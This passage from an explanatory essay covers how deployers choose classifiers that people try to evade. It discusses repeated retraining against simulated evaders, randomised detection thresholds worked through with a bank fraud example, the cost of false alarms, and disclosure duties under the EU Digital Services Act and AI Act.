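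The same idea can guide training. A program trains a classifier, lets a simulated evader alter each harmful item to get past it, adds the altered items to the training data and trains again. It repeats this until the evader produces no new items. Li and Vorobeychik prove that if the process converges, the resulting model minimises an upper limit on the adversarial risk. In their experiments, the process did almost as well as a method that calculates the best classifier exactly. It can also handle much larger problems and works with almost any kind of classifier.

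Li and Vorobeychik say that adding altered items once and retraining gives little protection. In the bank's case, a single round might teach the model to stop relying on timing, and thieves would then split their payments into smaller amounts. A second round would deal with that, and so on. Repeated retraining still depends on a simulation of how evaders behave. Li and Vorobeychik report that their approach holds up when the simulation is somewhat wrong, but it can't prepare a model for a trick that the designers left out of the simulation. Red-teaming can find some of these tricks, though its results apply only to the people who took part.

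A short live trial can mislead the bank, just as a held-out test can. If only 10% of the relevant thieves adapt within the first two weeks, A catches 87 payments out of 100 against B's 80, so the bank would choose A just before it started to fail. Handina and Mazumdar propose running each model class until both sides have settled down, then dropping the classes that are clearly worse. They prove that this finds the best class if the other side also adapts gradually by a standard learning method. The method would fail against a gang that held back its best trick until the trial was over.

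### Counting the errors on honest users

Evasion tests contain only harmful items, so the bank has to measure false positives separately on ordinary payments. In the worked example the two models produce the same number of false positives, but a model that is harder to evade will often produce more. In that case the bank must decide how many extra false positives are worth accepting.

Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a missed fraud costs $500, and a false alarm costs $5 in staff time and annoyance. If half the relevant thieves adapt, model B catches 25 more frauds than model A, which saves $12,500. B is then worth choosing if it produces fewer than 2,500 extra false alarms, or about 2.5% of honest payments. If nobody adapts, B catches 15 fewer frauds than A and isn't worth any extra false alarms.

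An average error rate can also hide which people these errors affect. The chatbot classifiers refused few ordinary requests but many difficult chemistry questions. A bank might find that most of its false alarms involve customers who travel a lot or send money abroad. It should check the error rates for such groups before it chooses a model.

### Adding randomness

If a classifier uses a fixed threshold, an evader can stop just short of it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) studies a game in which an attacker chooses how to attack at the same time as a defender chooses a classifier. If the defender detects him, the attacker keeps his reward but loses future opportunities. The defender wants to limit the attacker's gains without too many false alarms. The paper concludes that the defender must choose at random among several thresholds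 based on how much each kind of attack is worth to the attacker.

Suppose a thief can take $20, $50 or $100 in one payment. The bank checks payments afterwards, so he keeps the money, but if it flags the payment he loses the card, which is worth another $100 to him. If the bank flags every payment of $50 or more, he takes $20 each time. This rule also flags every payment of $50 or more by an honest customer.

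Now suppose the bank picks a rule at random for each payment. There is a 30% chance that the rule flags payments of $50 or more, a 50% chance that it flags only payments of $100, and a 20% chance that it flags nothing.

| Payment | Chance of a flag | Thief's gain after the expected loss of the card |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0% | $20 |
| $50 | 30% | $50 − $30 = $20 |
| $100 | 80% | $100 − $80 = $20 |

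The thief still can't gain more than $20 on average, even if he knows all the probabilities. But an honest customer who spends $50 has a 30% chance of being flagged instead of a certainty. The probabilities follow the pattern Dritsoula and colleagues found, in which the probability of each threshold is mainly proportional to the extra reward at that point. The thief gains an extra $30 by moving from $20 to $50 and an extra $50 by moving from $50 to $100, so the two thresholds have probabilities of 30% and 50%.

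This theoretical result assumes that the defender knows what each attack is worth and that the attacker loses something when detected. A spammer who loses nothing when a test message fails can send it again until it gets through. Randomness is more useful against a thief who loses a card if detected, or a terrorist group that may lose a member.

Random checks on payments that the model has cleared also show the bank how much fraud it misses.

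### Planning the updates

The choice of model also depends on how soon the deployer can replace it. Suppose that thieves learn about model A gradually, so that q rises by five percentage points a week. After t weeks, A catches 95 − 4t payments out of 100, which falls below B's 80 after a little less than four weeks. But A's average over the first T weeks is 95 − 2T, which stays above 80 for seven and a half weeks. If the bank can replace A every seven weeks with an equally accurate model that thieves must learn about from scratch, it catches more payments with a series of such models than with B.

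This requires the bank to find new features each time. If it retrains A on the same features, thieves may need only a few days to adjust, and the average falls much sooner. The bank also needs recent payments it knows to be fraudulent or honest. If customers take two months to report fraud, it can't train a useful replacement in seven weeks.

In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik called repeated retraining a weak solution, because evaders adapt quickly and labelling many new examples is expensive. If the deployer pays strangers online to do the labelling, some of them may mislabel items on purpose. A deployer that can't retrain quickly should give more weight to features that are hard for evaders to change. One with fast and reliable labels, such as a large email provider, can use more features that evaders will eventually learn to avoid.

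### Disclosure as part of the choice

What a deployer publishes about its model also affects how people respond, so the deployer should compare candidate models under the degree of disclosure it plans or the law requires. The rule that is most accurate when kept secret may not be the best once it is public, as the Kenyan experiment showed.

EU law treats recommenders and police systems differently. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include which criteria matter most and why, and any options users have for changing those parameters. This is close to what Levanon and Rosenfeld recommend when incentives are aligned, though Article 27 doesn't require platforms to publish exact weights.

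The EU's AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database. According to *Article 49*, the European Commission's online copy of the rule, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access.

Providers of these systems also have to register less about them. *Annex II*, published by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reproduces the list of required entries and marks those that don't apply to policing and borders. One exempt entry is the short description of the data a system uses and how it works, so even the authorities with access to the secure section won't find it there.

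The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not list Article 49, which requires such systems to be registered, among the postponed provisions, and the European Commission's text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to the article. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so the duty to register probably has little practical effect until December 2027, though the Omnibus doesn't say so directly.

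The AI Act will cover a high-risk system already in use by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Omnibus did not amend the Digital Services Act, so platforms must still explain their recommenders.

### The case against secrecy

The contrast between the two laws broadly fits the difference in incentives, but some kinds of disclosure help an evader much more than others. A thief who knows the bank's exact threshold can stay just below it. He learns much less from a list of features, and almost nothing from the model's error rates or the fact that the bank uses a detector. The public, however, can learn a lot from error rates. A public entry stating which system a police force uses, and for what purpose, would usually help offenders little.

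Secrecy also leaves mistakes uncorrected. A traveller who doesn't know a system has selected her can't point out that it matched her to the wrong person. If wrongly flagged people don't complain, the deployer also loses a source of correct labels and may train its next model on the same mistakes.

Evaders may learn the rule anyway. In a 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik cite their earlier result that if a computer can efficiently learn a type of classifier from examples, an attacker who can test such a classifier can also efficiently reconstruct it as precisely as he likes. Spammers and terrorist groups have an easier task, because they only need to get one message or one person through.

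Keeping the rule secret therefore hurts honest applicants more than fraudsters. Someone who applies for a loan once a year may never learn why she was refused, because disclosure was her only chance to understand the rule. Secrecy only delays a fraudster with 30 SIM cards, since he can compare 30 results to work out the rule.

This argument is weaker when evaders can't see any results, as is usual with network intrusion detectors. Even where testing is possible, an efficient method may still need more attempts than an evader can make. Secrecy then delays evasion, which helps if the deployer can update its model before evaders succeed.

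A deployer can also limit what it keeps secret. Gmail's defence against altered files uses a secret key, and replacing a leaked key is far easier than designing a new detector. A company can publish how such a system works and how often it makes mistakes without revealing the key.

Independent bodies can examine information that is withheld from the public. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that national bodies protecting fundamental rights can obtain AI Act documentation from the authorities that supervise the Act, if they need it for their work. Such a body could check a police system's error rates without publishing the system's threshold. But these checks can't replace complaints from the people affected, who often know best when a system is wrong about them.
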